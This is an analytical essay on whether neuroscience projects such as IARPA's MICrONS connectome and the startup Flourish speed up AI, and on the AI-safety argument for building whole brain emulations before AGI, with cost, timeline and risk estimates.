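IARPA put $100 million into the programme and recruited three teams, each with its own five-year plan, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"* (2016). David Cox led a team at Harvard that planned to record brain activity in rats while they learned to recognise objects. Tai Sing Lee of Carnegie Mellon worked with the geneticist George Church, who wanted to label every neuron with its own DNA sequence instead of tracing the wiring under a microscope,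 though nobody had yet made this labelling work. Andreas Tolias of Baylor College of Medicine worked with Clay Reid at the Allen Institute for Brain Science and Sebastian Seung at Princeton. Spice, writing for Carnegie Mellon, put the university's share at $12 million over five years, while the Allen Institute announced a contract for $18.7 million.

The step from brain data to software was always the vaguest part of the plan. Jacob Vogelstein, who managed the programme, told Scientific American that anyone who turns a theory of perception into working code has to make millions of small choices. Most combinations of those choices don't produce a good algorithm, and he hoped that measurements of the brain would rule out most of the bad ones. One theory the teams wanted to try was "analysis by synthesis", in which the brain continually guesses what is in front of it and checks the guess against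 the signals from the eyes. The cortex has many connections that run from later stages of processing back to earlier ones, and these could carry the guesses.

The plan depends on somebody already having roughly the right theory and needing only its parameters. David Mumford, a mathematician who had supervised Lee's doctorate and was not involved in MICrONS, praised the mapping but told Scientific American that transferring the results to artificial networks was "a little more far out".

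### How the researchers mapped a cubic millimetre

In April 2025, Bae and colleagues published the Baylor, Allen and Princeton team's dataset from one mouse. The team recorded the activity of neurons in the living animal, sliced and photographed the same tissue, and traced the cells through the photographs.

The researchers recorded an estimated 75,909 neurons in a mouse genetically modified so that its excitatory neurons (those that encourage other neurons to fire) glow more brightly when active. When a neuron fires, calcium flows into it and binds to a fluorescent protein. A two-photon microscope, which can focus its laser well below the surface of living tissue, detects the glow. The mouse stood on a treadmill with its head fixed and watched film clips, sports footage, views from a virtual world and artificial patterns, while a camera recorded where its left eye was pointing and how wide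 the pupil was. The researchers did fourteen scans over about a week, each lasting around 84 minutes, and repeated one minute of video ten times in every scan to measure how reliably each neuron responded.

Baylor then shipped the mouse to the Allen Institute in Seattle, where researchers removed the same piece of cortex and cut it into 27,972 slices, each nominally 40 nanometres thick. The cutting took twelve days. People watched the cutting machine in shifts around the clock, because losing several slices in a row would have broken the path of every cell that ran through them.

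The finest branches of neurons are too small to see with an ordinary microscope, so the slices had to be thin enough for a transmission electron microscope, which sends a beam of electrons through them. Electrons have a much shorter wavelength than light, so they can reveal much smaller details, and a stain of heavy metals makes the cells' membranes show up dark. Five automated microscopes spent about six months photographing 26,652 of the slices at a resolution of around 4 nanometres. They produced two petabytes of images, enough to fill about 2.5 million CDs.

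Tracing began at Princeton. Software stitched together some 95 million pictures and corrected for folds and cracks. A convolutional network then estimated how likely neighbouring points in the images were to be inside the same cell, and another program joined the regions where this likelihood was high. Another network detected synapses. The design of these networks goes back to Hubel and Wiesel's work on the visual cortex, so neuroscience was benefiting from AI it had helped to inspire.

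The reconstruction has more than 200,000 cells, not all of them neurons, and software marked 524 million synapses in it. In spot checks, 96% of the marked synapses were real, and the software found 89% of the synapses that people found. If these rates hold throughout the volume, about 21 million of the marked synapses are false and the software missed roughly 62 million real ones.

Axons, the long thin fibres that carry a neuron's output, are the harder problem. One wrong join can give a neuron hundreds of connections that belong to another. By September 2024 people and programs had made over a million corrections, and the researchers had checked the axons of 1,433 neurons to varying degrees. That is under 2% of the 84,035 neurons they had separated in the larger, better-studied part of the volume, so most of the wiring diagram is still a draft. An axon needs between 100 and 1,000 corrections,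 and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 a week. At that speed, checking the remaining axons by hand would take roughly 300 to 3,000 person-years, though better software will greatly reduce that time.

Finally, the researchers matched the two sets of images to learn which traced neuron had produced which recording. They used blood vessels and cell bodies visible in both as landmarks. Experts matched 15,439 neurons by eye, and automatic methods have matched about twice as many, but less accurately.

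As science, MICrONS was a success. In 1979 Francis Crick said it was no use asking for an exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain, together with the firing of all its neurons. The MICrONS researchers have come much closer to this than he thought possible. They found that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other, both within and across layers and visual areas. Their tools also helped other groups map the whole brain of a fly.

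It is less clear that they collected the right data for IARPA's purpose. IARPA wanted to know the brain's learning rules, but this mouse was watching videos and had no task to learn. The electron microscopes then captured its synapses at a single moment, so the data don't show how any synapse changed. The recordings also leave out inhibitory neurons, which quieten other cells and strongly influence what a circuit does. The rats that Cox's team planned to train would have been better for studying learning.

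### What reached machine learning

The clearest result for AI came in 2019, before the map was ready. In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (2019), Li, Brendel and colleagues, who had IARPA funding and worked partly at Baylor, addressed a well-known weakness of image-recognition networks. A little random noise, or a small change carefully chosen by an attacker, can make a network misclassify a picture that people still recognise easily.

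They showed 5,100 greyscale images to mice and recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time. For every pair of images they worked out how similar the mouse's responses were, on a scale from −1 to 1. Then they trained a network to classify pictures while penalising it whenever its own internal responses to a pair were more or less alike than the mouse's. This is called regularisation, which means adding a term to the training objective that favours some solutions over others. The objective was

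L = L_task + α · L_similarity

with, for each pair of images,

L_similarity = (artanh S_network − artanh S_mouse)²

S is the similarity, α sets the weight of the mouse data, and the function artanh stretches differences near the ends of the scale. For example, if the mouse's responses to two pictures have a similarity of 0.6 and the network's have 0.2, the penalty is (0.69 − 0.20)², or about 0.24. The penalty is zero when the two similarities are equal.

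At the highest level of noise, the network with mouse data classified about 50% of the pictures correctly, against about 20% for an ordinary network and 10% for guessing among the ten classes. Shuffled mouse data also helped, but less. The gain against deliberate attacks was small. An attacker typically had to change the pixels by up to 0.0034 units to fool the network, compared with 0.0025 for an ordinary one. Networks trained on examples of such attacks withstood changes of 0.029, though Li and colleagues point out that this training takes a lot of computation and does badly against other kinds of attack.

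IARPA wrote in its closing summary, *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks* (2022), that in mid-2019 the programme had shown for the first time that a "neurally informed algorithm" could beat the state of the art. It did not name the algorithm or the test, so the claim is hard to check. It also wrote that the teams had delivered algorithms that were more robust to noise, which fits the mouse experiment well. Neither reported result comes close to revolutionising machine learning.

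Later work suggests that the mouse data wasn't needed. Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, found that the similarities from the mouse data correlated closely (0.83) with a much simpler measure, how alike the two pictures are pixel by pixel. So they replaced the mouse data with a rule that gives pairs a target of about 1 if their pixel similarity is above a threshold, usually 0.8, about −1 if it is below −0.8, and 0 otherwise. Networks trained with this rule were as robust as those trained with mouse data, and both failed against the same type of attack.

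It seems fair to credit the mouse data with the discovery, since apparently nobody had tried the rule before the data suggested it. But the idea is simple enough that an engineer might have found it without any recordings, and even its final form does not match the best defences. The speed-up to AI from this line of work is probably close to zero.

Other researchers have had similar results with different animals. In *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (2021), a network trained at the same time to classify images and to predict the activity of a monkey's visual cortex also became more robust. All of these experiments used recordings of activity and didn't need a wiring diagram.

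Researchers have also tried to use the wiring itself. In *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026) built recurrent networks, whose units feed signals back to one another, from nearly 12,000 MICrONS neurons. They compared eleven versions on three small decision tasks, such as responding to one signal and holding back at another. Two versions that used all the cortical data were right 87% to 99% of the time, while several of the plainer networks did little better than chance on two of the tasks. The tasks are very easy by current standards, so the plainer networks might have succeeded with better tuning.

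The experiment is more useful for showing which data mattered. Most of the gain came from setting the network's starting weights according to how strongly the neurons' activity was correlated. Those correlations came from recordings of activity, so the largest gain did not depend on the traced wiring. Placing the units at the real neurons' positions helped somewhat, and the terms that Shakiba and colleagues derived from the connections helped least and only on some tasks. The networks did equally well when the researchers shuffled which neuron got which starting weights, so keeping each weight with its original neuron's position didn't matter.

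In another attempt to use the wiring, *BioNIC*, Prasanth and Tivnan (2026) took an ordinary network for recognising emotions in photographs of faces and deleted every connection in its middle layers that had no counterpart in a column of the MICrONS mouse's cortex. The resulting network was right 59.8% of the time. They cite a conventional network that reached 73.3%, and the winner of a 2013 competition on the same photographs reached 71.2%.

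Networks based on fly wiring have done better. In *Biological Processing Units* (2025), researchers built a network with the fixed connections of a fly's brain and trained only the parts around it. It got 58% right on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, compared with 52% for a simple network of similar size and well over 90% for good conventional networks. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (Li, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that came within three percentage points of ResNet18, a popular small network, on a large image-recognition benchmark. But ResNet18 dates from 2015, so the fly-based design has only nearly caught up with the engineering of a decade ago.

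A sharper test is to compare real wiring with a scrambled version in which every neuron keeps the same number of connections. In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026), the fly's real wiring beat the scrambled version at addition and at matching simple English descriptions to events. Wiring therefore seems able to contain something useful, though the researchers describe the evidence on this point as mixed.

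Digital twins are deep networks that learn to predict how each recorded neuron will respond to a video. Researchers can use them to run experiments that would take far too long with a live mouse. The MICrONS team built one for its mouse and described it in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, published alongside the map. In Zanichelli and colleagues' terms, it is a simulation, not an emulation. It has been very helpful for neuroscience, and it contributed to the finding that similar neurons connect to each other. But it is an application of deep learning, and no AI developer appears to have taken an algorithm from it.

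No widely used AI system seems to be based on MICrONS. An intelligence agency might be using one in secret, but the published results give little reason to suspect it. AI developers have since reached much of IARPA's goal by other means. Networks trained on huge collections of images can now take one picture of an unfamiliar object and find others like it, which is roughly what Sandia planned to test. These networks needed far more data than a child does, so how the brain learns from so little is still unexplained, but that doesn't matter to an analyst who needs to find a vehicle in satellite images.

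### Flourish

Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon founded Flourish in 2025. Reardon had worked on Microsoft's Internet Explorer and later co-founded CTRL-Labs, whose technology Meta now uses in a wristband that reads hand gestures. Deutscher (2026), in *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*, relays a Wired report that the company raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Bezos, at a valuation of $2.5 billion. The other investors include Lux Capital and GV, which belongs to Google's parent company. According to HeadTopics' *ジェフ・ベゾスが出資、「知能のアルゴリズム」を探す大胆な挑戦*, a Japanese summary of Wired's report, Bezos committed his first $50 million after reading a two-page document.

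Flourish wants to fix current AI's high energy use and its inability to keep learning. It says that a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a brain to process information, and it hopes to cut that energy use by more than a factor of ten. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so this would mean going from around 600 watts to less than 60. The comparison is imperfect because a card can serve many users at once.

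Reardon also contrasts a language model, which reads practically every book ever written many times over, with a baby who learns English after hearing about 200,000 words. His general point is right, but the number must be far too low, since a baby who heard only 5,000 words a day would reach it in forty days.

Flourish plans to open its own neuroscience laboratory, equip it with electron microscopes and study cortical columns to find the algorithm. The microscopes can cost millions of dollars each, but MICrONS used only five, so Flourish can afford to map much more tissue than MICrONS did. Mapping a whole mouse brain, let alone a human one, would cost far more. Flourish can also start from the MICrONS data, which anyone may download. Deutscher writes that the company expects a breakthrough within five years.

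Before that, Flourish intends to put a continuously learning model on consumer devices, and it is reportedly talking to a chipmaker. This is a little odd, because if the company can already build such a model, it can do so without the discovery its laboratory is meant to make. The product may use ideas neuroscientists have long had, such as replay, or it may be ordinary engineering.

Flourish doesn't appear to have published any results, on neurons or AI. It also doesn't seem to have said anything publicly about safety, such as what it would do if it found a learning algorithm that made AI much more capable. A safety statement mattered less for MICrONS, because the researchers released their data to everyone and the gains for AI were small. Flourish is aiming for a system that equals the human brain in computing, learning efficiency and power use. If it came close, a private company and its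 investors would initially decide whom to tell.

### What the two projects can reveal about the speed-up

Flourish's $500 million is five times the budget of MICrONS, and between an eighth and a quarter of the LessWrong memo's estimate of the world's yearly spending on the neuroscience most relevant to computation. But AI developers spend that much on research and development every one to two days, based on the memo's estimate of worldwide spending. So Flourish might well change how fast people learn about the cortex, while having almost no effect on AI unless it finds something that the much larger conventional effort has missed.

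Suppose that in 2031 Flourish announces a network that learns all day on 50 watts without forgetting. This would be strong evidence that AI can still gain from the brain, but only if the cortical data were responsible. Attias and colleagues' experiment is a good model for checking this. Researchers could replace the data with something simpler, or shuffle them, and see whether the improvement disappears. If it didn't, Flourish's success would show only that talented engineers with $500 million can improve AI.

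The size of the speed-up would still depend on how long other developers would have taken. If Flourish had a 10% chance of finding such an algorithm in 2031, and other developers would otherwise have needed until 2036, the average gain would be six months. If there were also an even chance that other developers would find one before 2031, the average gain would fall to three months. These numbers are only an illustration, and the gain applies to continuous learning, not to AGI. The energy savings would probably speed up AI development less than one might expect from the wattage, because chips and staff cost AI developers more than electricity does.

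Failure would be harder to interpret. The disappointing results from MICrONS fit Gershman's view that recording the visual cortex is not enough to reveal its algorithm, but they don't confirm it, because the researchers studied one mouse that was not learning anything and have checked only a small part of its wiring. A defender can reasonably say that the search has hardly begun. Flourish would be a better test because it has more money and only one purpose. If it mapped many columns in animals that were learning and still found nothing usable, that defense would be less convincing.

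If Flourish's search for the algorithm fails, outsiders might never hear about it. IARPA's researchers published what they found whether or not it helped AI, but a company has no obligation to do so. If the consumer product sells despite the failure, Flourish could easily go on describing it as inspired by the brain.

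## The proposal to build brain emulations before advanced AI

MICrONS and Flourish looked to the cortex for ways to build better AI. Some people who fear advanced AI also want faster brain research, but because they hope the first artificial minds as capable as a person will be emulations, meaning copies of actual people. A copied person would have human motives, so the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might be less dangerous if emulations came first. This is probably the strongest case for faster brain research, because it requires only that emulations come before other kinds of AGI, not that AGI itself come sooner.

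### Why an emulated person might be safer

Bostrom and his Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg worked out the technical requirements in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). They expected emulation to give neuroscientists an ideal test bed, and thought copyable brains could transform the economy and perhaps give people backups of themselves.

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon connected brain emulation with AI safety. She didn't think a world of emulations would last, because if human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it faster. But they might also do it more carefully. She imagined an arms race in which one country is four years ahead, as the United States was with the atomic bomb. If that country had emulations that ran a thousand times faster than a brain, its lead would give them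 four thousand years of thinking time, which it could use to work on safeguards.

Emulations would also be unusually easy to supervise. Their makers could save a researcher's state when the researcher was most productive and restore it whenever the work got worse. They could also test the same person many times and assign copies to jobs where that person had proved reliable.

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, added that psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies in people, whereas nobody has comparable experience with an AI built from scratch. He also expected the public to insist on uploading unusually ethical people, at least at first. But he conceded that this might not last if companies made emulations for profit, because they would copy the most profitable workers. Competition could also tempt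 them to neglect safety when they built the next kind of AI.

Such close control could also make an emulation's life terrible. *Can software suffer?* (2014) reported Sandberg's warning that emulating even animals raises serious ethical problems. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) called the moral status of emulated animals uncertain and proposed judging their treatment by analogy with the originals, so a researcher who wouldn't hurt a mouse without good reason shouldn't hurt an emulated one either. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a human emulation called Emma. To make her safe, her makers deceive her, erase her memory, and induce fear whenever she has an unwanted thought, and her copies go through about ten billion subjective years of testing. Several of these methods resemble ones Salamon counted as advantages, though she allowed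 that moral objections might rule them out. The profile by 80,000 Hours also lists prolonged suffering among the dangers of emulation. This research is riskier in that it could harm its own subjects, and copying could create an enormous number of them.

### Two dangerous steps instead of one

Bostrom assessed the proposal in chapter 14 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 27*, a summary for an online reading group, he considered three possible advantages of emulations and had doubts about each. People understand how human minds perform, but they would understand modified emulations less well. Emulations would inherit human values, but humans are often not very nice, and an emulation could be able to do paid work before it was accurate enough to keep the original person's values. Emulations might also lead to a slower rise in machine intelligence, which would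 leave more time to respond but make it more likely that several powers ended up competing, and Bostrom thought that was probably bad.

His main objection was that emulation adds a dangerous step without removing the later one. An AI designed from scratch can eventually outdo any emulation because it isn't tied to the brain's architecture. So even if emulations arrived safely, humanity would still have to survive superintelligence. If superintelligence came first and went well, it could presumably manage the arrival of emulations.

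Suppose, for illustration, that the arrival of superintelligence carries a 20% risk of existential catastrophe without emulations, but 15% if emulations come first and help with it. Suppose also that the arrival of emulations carries a 10% risk of its own. The chance of surviving both steps is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, so building emulations first raises the total risk from 20% to 23.5%, even though it makes superintelligence safer.

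More generally, let e be the risk from emulations, a the risk from superintelligence without them, and a′ the risk from superintelligence after them. Emulation first is safer only if

a′ < (a − e) / (1 − e)

If e is 10% and a is 20%, building emulations first is safer only if a′ is below 11.1%, so emulations would have to cut the later risk almost in half. If a is 50%, a′ only has to be below 44.4%, a reduction of about a ninth. This agrees with Bostrom's view that the proposal looks better to people who are pessimistic about humanity's ability to control AI. If a is below 10%, building emulations first can't be safer, however much they reduce the later risk.

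Bostrom gave reasons to expect that emulations would make the later transition to superintelligent AI safer. The world would already contain many fast digital minds when superintelligence arrived, so the change would be less abrupt. Enhanced emulations would be closer to the AI in intelligence than humans are and might control it more easily. The group that built the first emulations might also have a long enough lead to develop AI without rushing. He concluded that the transition to emulations is probably safer than going straight to AI, but that the balance is unclear once the second transition, from emulations to AI, is included.

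Eth accepted that there are two transitions and still favoured emulation first. He thought the first would be fairly safe, because the world already has billions of minds at human level and none has taken it over. He also argued that if a team of fast, capable emulations couldn't build a safe AI, ordinary humans would be even less likely to succeed. The second point is a good argument for a low a′, but he may underestimate e, because emulations could coordinate in ways that seven billion separate people never have. Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition would favour groups of related copies whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group.

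Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, looked at what might change e. They concluded that emulation is probably safer if it comes early, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. This fits poorly with Salamon's plan, since computers fast enough to turn four years into four thousand would also make the arrival of emulations more sudden. Eckersley and Sandberg also thought, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more emulations at the start. In their view, a lot depends on computer security. If thieves could easily steal computing time, emulations would be more likely to destabilise relations between countries, and publishing the technology openly might make matters worse. They tentatively favoured open research because they thought computers could probably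 be made secure enough.

All of this assumes that emulation research produces emulations, but it might produce neuromorphic AI first, which Bostrom considered the most dangerous kind of AI. Salamon was least sure about this part of her argument. Emulation needs computers, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and progress in any of them also helps people building brain-like AI. In a discussion summarised in Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, however, Randal Koene and Sandberg doubted that the research would help AI very much.

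### What exists for worm, fly, mouse and human

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, held workshops on emulation in 2023 and 2024. At one that Sandberg co-organised, David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, presented a plan for uploading human minds. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* records a later discussion of the plan. The discussion's organiser called the plan "huge if true".

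An emulation needs a map of the brain's wiring, recordings of neural activity, and a model that combines the two. Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed the evidence in their 2025 report, and Max Schons, a co-author, updated that review in an essay for Asimov Press. The table shows what researchers had by then.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Activity recordings | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten, the first from 1986 | About half the neurons, for minutes | Crawls in a simulated world |
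| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain | Tens of thousands of neurons | Feeding and grooming responses |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³ of cortex, mostly unchecked | Up to a million neurons in the cortex | Parts of the brain, such as 50,000 neurons of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex, with 104 neurons fully checked | Very small areas, in patients | 86 billion simplified neurons with guessed wiring |

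The models are less impressive than they may look. The fly model, published by a Berkeley group in 2024, uses the real wiring diagram of a fly's brain. When simulated sugar activates its taste neurons, the activity that spreads through the brain roughly matches recordings from live flies. But the researchers silenced most of the virtual brain so that it wouldn't interfere, and the model can't fly, court or learn. The human model, from Fudan University in Shanghai, ran on 14,000 graphics processors and took about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. The MRI scan of one researcher's brain that supplied its wiring was far too coarse to show individual cells, and each simulated neuron had around 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

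Critics of emulation often point out that nobody has emulated the worm C. elegans, even though it has only 300 neurons and researchers have had its wiring diagram for forty years. Schons replies that the data on its activity are still missing. A crawling worm swings its head and twists its body so much that software loses track of the cells, and the best recordings of freely moving worms cover less than a third of the neurons. This explanation is reasonable, but experiments on the worm have also shown a problem with relying on wiring. When researchers activated neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded, across 23,433 pairs, the signals often didn't travel as the wiring diagram predicted. Some signals travel as chemicals outside the synapses, a route the diagram leaves out.

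Activity data will be much harder to get for larger brains. No experiment has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm. By Schons's figures, the best mouse recordings take about 20 million measurements a second (a million cells, 20 times a second each), and covering the whole brain at a useful speed would require 14 billion, or 700 times as many. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the report, estimates that the ability to collect data grows roughly fivefold per decade. At that rate, closing the gap for the mouse would take about forty years. Light also doesn't travel far through brain tissue, and electrodes damage it, so for mammals Zanichelli and colleagues hope to infer how neurons behave from their structure and molecules. They would work out the relationship in small animals, where researchers can measure nearly everything, and then apply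 it to larger ones, though nobody knows yet whether this will work.

### Why a wiring map can't learn

A wiring map also leaves out the brain's learning rules, and a few minutes of recording can't reveal them either. Similarly, a copy of a trained perceptron that had its weights but not Rosenblatt's rule for changing them would keep giving the same answers even when they were wrong.

A map of a brain can show how strong a synapse is without showing the rule by which its strength changes. The synapse might get stronger whenever the two cells it connects fire within 20 milliseconds of each other, or only if dopamine also arrives soon afterwards. Two emulations that used different rules would behave identically at first but gradually become different people. An emulation with no such rule couldn't form lasting memories.

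Most existing models are of this frozen kind, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the 2026 LessWrong memo cited earlier. The memo predicts that a frozen emulation would behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. That might be long enough to study perception, but an emulated safety researcher would have to remember an experiment from hours earlier.

The learning rules are hard to find because researchers would have to follow particular synapses for hours or days, and the most detailed microscopes, such as those used in MICrONS, show them at only one moment. Changes in synapses also depend on proteins, hormones and sleep. Eth expected small errors in an emulation to be tolerable because the brain is resilient. The memo's author partly agrees, since people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. But benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives,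 impair the formation of memories, and lack of sleep badly disrupts their storage. So an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might seem fine on its first day and then drift, somewhat like a person who takes a drug for years. This is the worst kind of error for the safety argument, which depends on preserving the person's motives.

One way to discover the rules would be to grow human neurons in dishes, stimulate them, preserve them at set times and measure what had changed. The memo estimates that each measurement would cost $30–100. Nobody knows how many measurements are necessary, but a million would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion.

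### Costs and expected dates

Mapping a connectome has become much cheaper per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron and that recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100. At $100 per neuron, a human connectome would still cost $8.6 trillion. Mouse neurons are larger and more branched than those of a fly or young fish, and Schons estimates that checking alone costs about $1,000 per neuron for rodents. The full cost per neuron would have to fall to $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human to bring the cost of a whole connectome down to $1 billion.

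Schons thinks a mouse connectome is within reach and expects the first to cost a few hundred million dollars. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that photographing a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and that correcting the traced neurons by hand would cost another $7–21 billion. Google has since released PATHFINDER, a program that cuts the human work by a factor of about 80, which would bring the cost of correction down to roughly $90–260 million. Expansion microscopy could also help by swelling the tissue until ordinary light microscopes can show its synapses, as could protein barcodes, which give each neuron its own combination of colours so that software can tell neighbouring cells apart.

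For a human, he multiplies by roughly a thousand and gets about $100 billion for the first connectome and tens of billions for each one after that. The memo's estimate for the scan is lower, at around $4 billion, but it depends on researchers being able to combine very fast microscopes with a preparation that so far works on small samples. With electron microscopes, its estimate is also about $100 billion.

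Schons gives these rough dates for emulations:

- an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or a young fish, in three to eight years, for around $100 million
- a mouse in the 2030s, for about $1 billion
- a human by the late 2040s, for tens of billions of dollars

He says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human emulation twenty to fifty years longer. His budget for a human emulation is lower than his cost estimate for the first human connectome, even though the emulation needs activity data and a model as well as a map. The two figures are compatible only if mapping gets much cheaper in the meantime.

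These emulations would also be the wrong kind for the safety argument. Because no single brain will provide enough data, Schons expects the first ones to combine measurements from many brains. They would be generic humans, without anyone's memories or character, so developers could not choose an especially trustworthy person to copy. Eth places a generic emulation between neuromorphic AI and a true copy. He thinks safety first falls and then rises as AI becomes more like a brain, because a partial resemblance makes a system messy without giving it human compassion. A generic emulation might therefore be less safe than an AI designed from scratch or a faithful copy of a good person.

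### Whether emulations would arrive in time

The memo's author expects AGI within twenty years and probably within five to ten, so emulation would come too late if Schons's dates are right. Spending on emulation at the scale of AI investment could bring it forward, but the author thinks that is unlikely before AGI.

AGI could then speed up emulation, but the work would still take time. It could check the tracing and design the experiments, but neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature, and preparing a brain for scanning takes at least several weeks. Researchers would probably want to test the whole procedure on mice first, because scanning destroys the brain and can't be repeated on the same person. Scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes. The author's most optimistic estimate is that emulation would arrive six months after AGI, but more than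 a year seems more realistic, and ordinary AI could keep improving during that time.

Early emulations would also be slow and expensive. The memo's central estimate is that one emulation would need about 20,000 H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI, mostly for their memory. The state of the brain's 170 trillion synapses would take up around 2 petabytes after the weakest had been removed, though nobody has shown that an emulation would still work properly without them. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storage alone would require about 25,000 chips, which the author rounds down to 20,000. With Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra, which holds 288 gigabytes, the number would fall to about 7,000.

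At $2 an hour for each H100, an emulation would cost $40,000 an hour. It could run at up to about five times human speed. The simulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and all the chips have to finish a step before any can begin the next. At ten times human speed, each step would have to finish in 10 microseconds, but the calculations for the neurons alone would take about 11. At five times human speed, Salamon's four-year lead would allow twenty years of thought rather than four thousand. That could still be very valuable, but it would hardly settle the matter.

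The author concludes that emulations could never compete with AI for ordinary work, which seems right. Cost is a weaker objection to using them as a small safety team. A hundred emulations running for a year would cost about $35 billion and could do up to five hundred years of thinking. A government that believed human survival was at stake could afford that. But it would have to trust the emulations more than ordinary human researchers with AI assistants, who would be far cheaper. The author suspects an early upload might be "effectively drunk or insane".

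### What a pause in AI would change

If AI development continues at full speed, emulations will almost certainly come too late to be the first step. The memo therefore calculates the value of funding them now from a scenario in which the world has nearly built AGI, recognises the danger and agrees to a moratorium, and then uses emulations to find a safer way forward. Faster emulation matters only if it arrives just before the moratorium would have collapsed. Let h be the chance each month that the moratorium collapses, T the number of months needed to build emulations, and Δ the number of months saved by earlier research. The chance that the saved time makes the difference is then about

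h · Δ · e^(−h·T)

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. The author sets T at 12 months and assumes that $100 million spent before AGI would save about 0.3 months, because AGI would quickly redo most of the earlier work. The formula gives its highest value, about 0.9%, when the moratorium lasts a year on average. If it were very stable, emulations would arrive in time anyway, and if it were very fragile, they would be too late either way. The author takes 0.3% as a more realistic figure.

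The author gives a 1% chance that copies of trusted people would be useful and that the world would agree on a moratorium. In that case, having emulations in time would reduce existential risk by 10 percentage points. Multiplying 0.3% by 1% by 10 points gives a reduction of 0.0003 percentage points, or three chances in a million, for $100 million. The memo expresses this as 0.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per billion dollars. The rate for the first $10 million is higher, at 1.5 basis points per billion, because early money saves more time per dollar.

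This result depends most on the 1% chance, which is a guess, and changes in proportion to it. An estimate of 20% would give 6 basis points per billion instead of 0.3. The 10 points are also a guess, which the author considers generous.

A long pause would change more than the 1%. The calculation assumes that AGI, or something close to it, will do the neuroscience, so emulations take only a year and early research saves little. If governments held AI well short of AGI for decades, human scientists would have to do most of the work, and research done now would keep much more of its value. Suppose emulation would take 25 years under such a pause, and $100 million now would bring it forward by one year. This isn't absurd, since $100 million is about the price of the insect-scale project that has to come before anything larger. If the pause lasted 25 years on average, the formula gives about 1.5%.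 Reducing that by two thirds, as the author did, leaves 0.5%. With a 5% chance of such a pause and of useful emulations, and the same 10 points at stake, the result is about 2.5 basis points per billion dollars, eight times the memo's figure. These inputs are no better founded than the memo's, but they show how much its conclusion depends on assuming that a pause would be short and late.

The story of Emma in Bradley and Saad's paper takes place after a long pause of this kind. AI causes a series of catastrophes in the 2030s, governments ban anything more advanced than the leading model of 2030, and by 2080 emulation is the most promising route to AGI. Emulations do come first, but governments wrote the ban with deep learning in mind, and it doesn't stop the leading emulation company. Most people dismiss the few researchers who warn about unsafe emulations, and the company prepares special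 editions of Emma for armies and totalitarian regimes.

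## Whether partial brain emulations would speed AI first

Researchers trying to copy a person's brain will learn a great deal about brains before they can copy one. Bostrom worried that AI developers would use that knowledge to build neuromorphic AI, which might have much of a brain's ability without any person's motives. Trying to develop emulations first could therefore hasten the kind of AI he considered most dangerous.

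How much this matters depends on which technology is ready last. 80,000 Hours expects scanning and simulation to delay emulation more than gaps in knowledge will. If so, researchers could have much of the knowledge years before they have an emulation, and AI developers could use it in the meantime.

Some supporters of emulation hope for this kind of transfer. In an essay for Asimov Press, Schons describes emulations as a tool for studying the computational solutions that nature has found, "so that we might deploy them elsewhere". He took up the subject mainly to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, but he is now less certain that emulation would reduce them.

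### Why useful parts might come before the whole

In 2026 a critic of emulation research turned Bostrom's worry into a general case against the field. The critic objects to what researchers would have to discover on the way to a finished emulation, not to the emulation itself. A faithful copy of a person could think quickly, improve its own mind and perhaps protect everyone from badly aligned AI, and the critic thinks this would justify the risk of giving one person so much power. The critic thinks that solving almost the whole problem would be very good, but that solving between 5% and 95% of it would be bad, and that most research programmes that make progress will end up in that range.

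By the critic's definition, a partial emulation can be as small as an accurate model of how a single neuron behaves over days, because that model would include how the neuron learns. The definition also covers the tools and methods for making such a model, even if nobody has made one yet.

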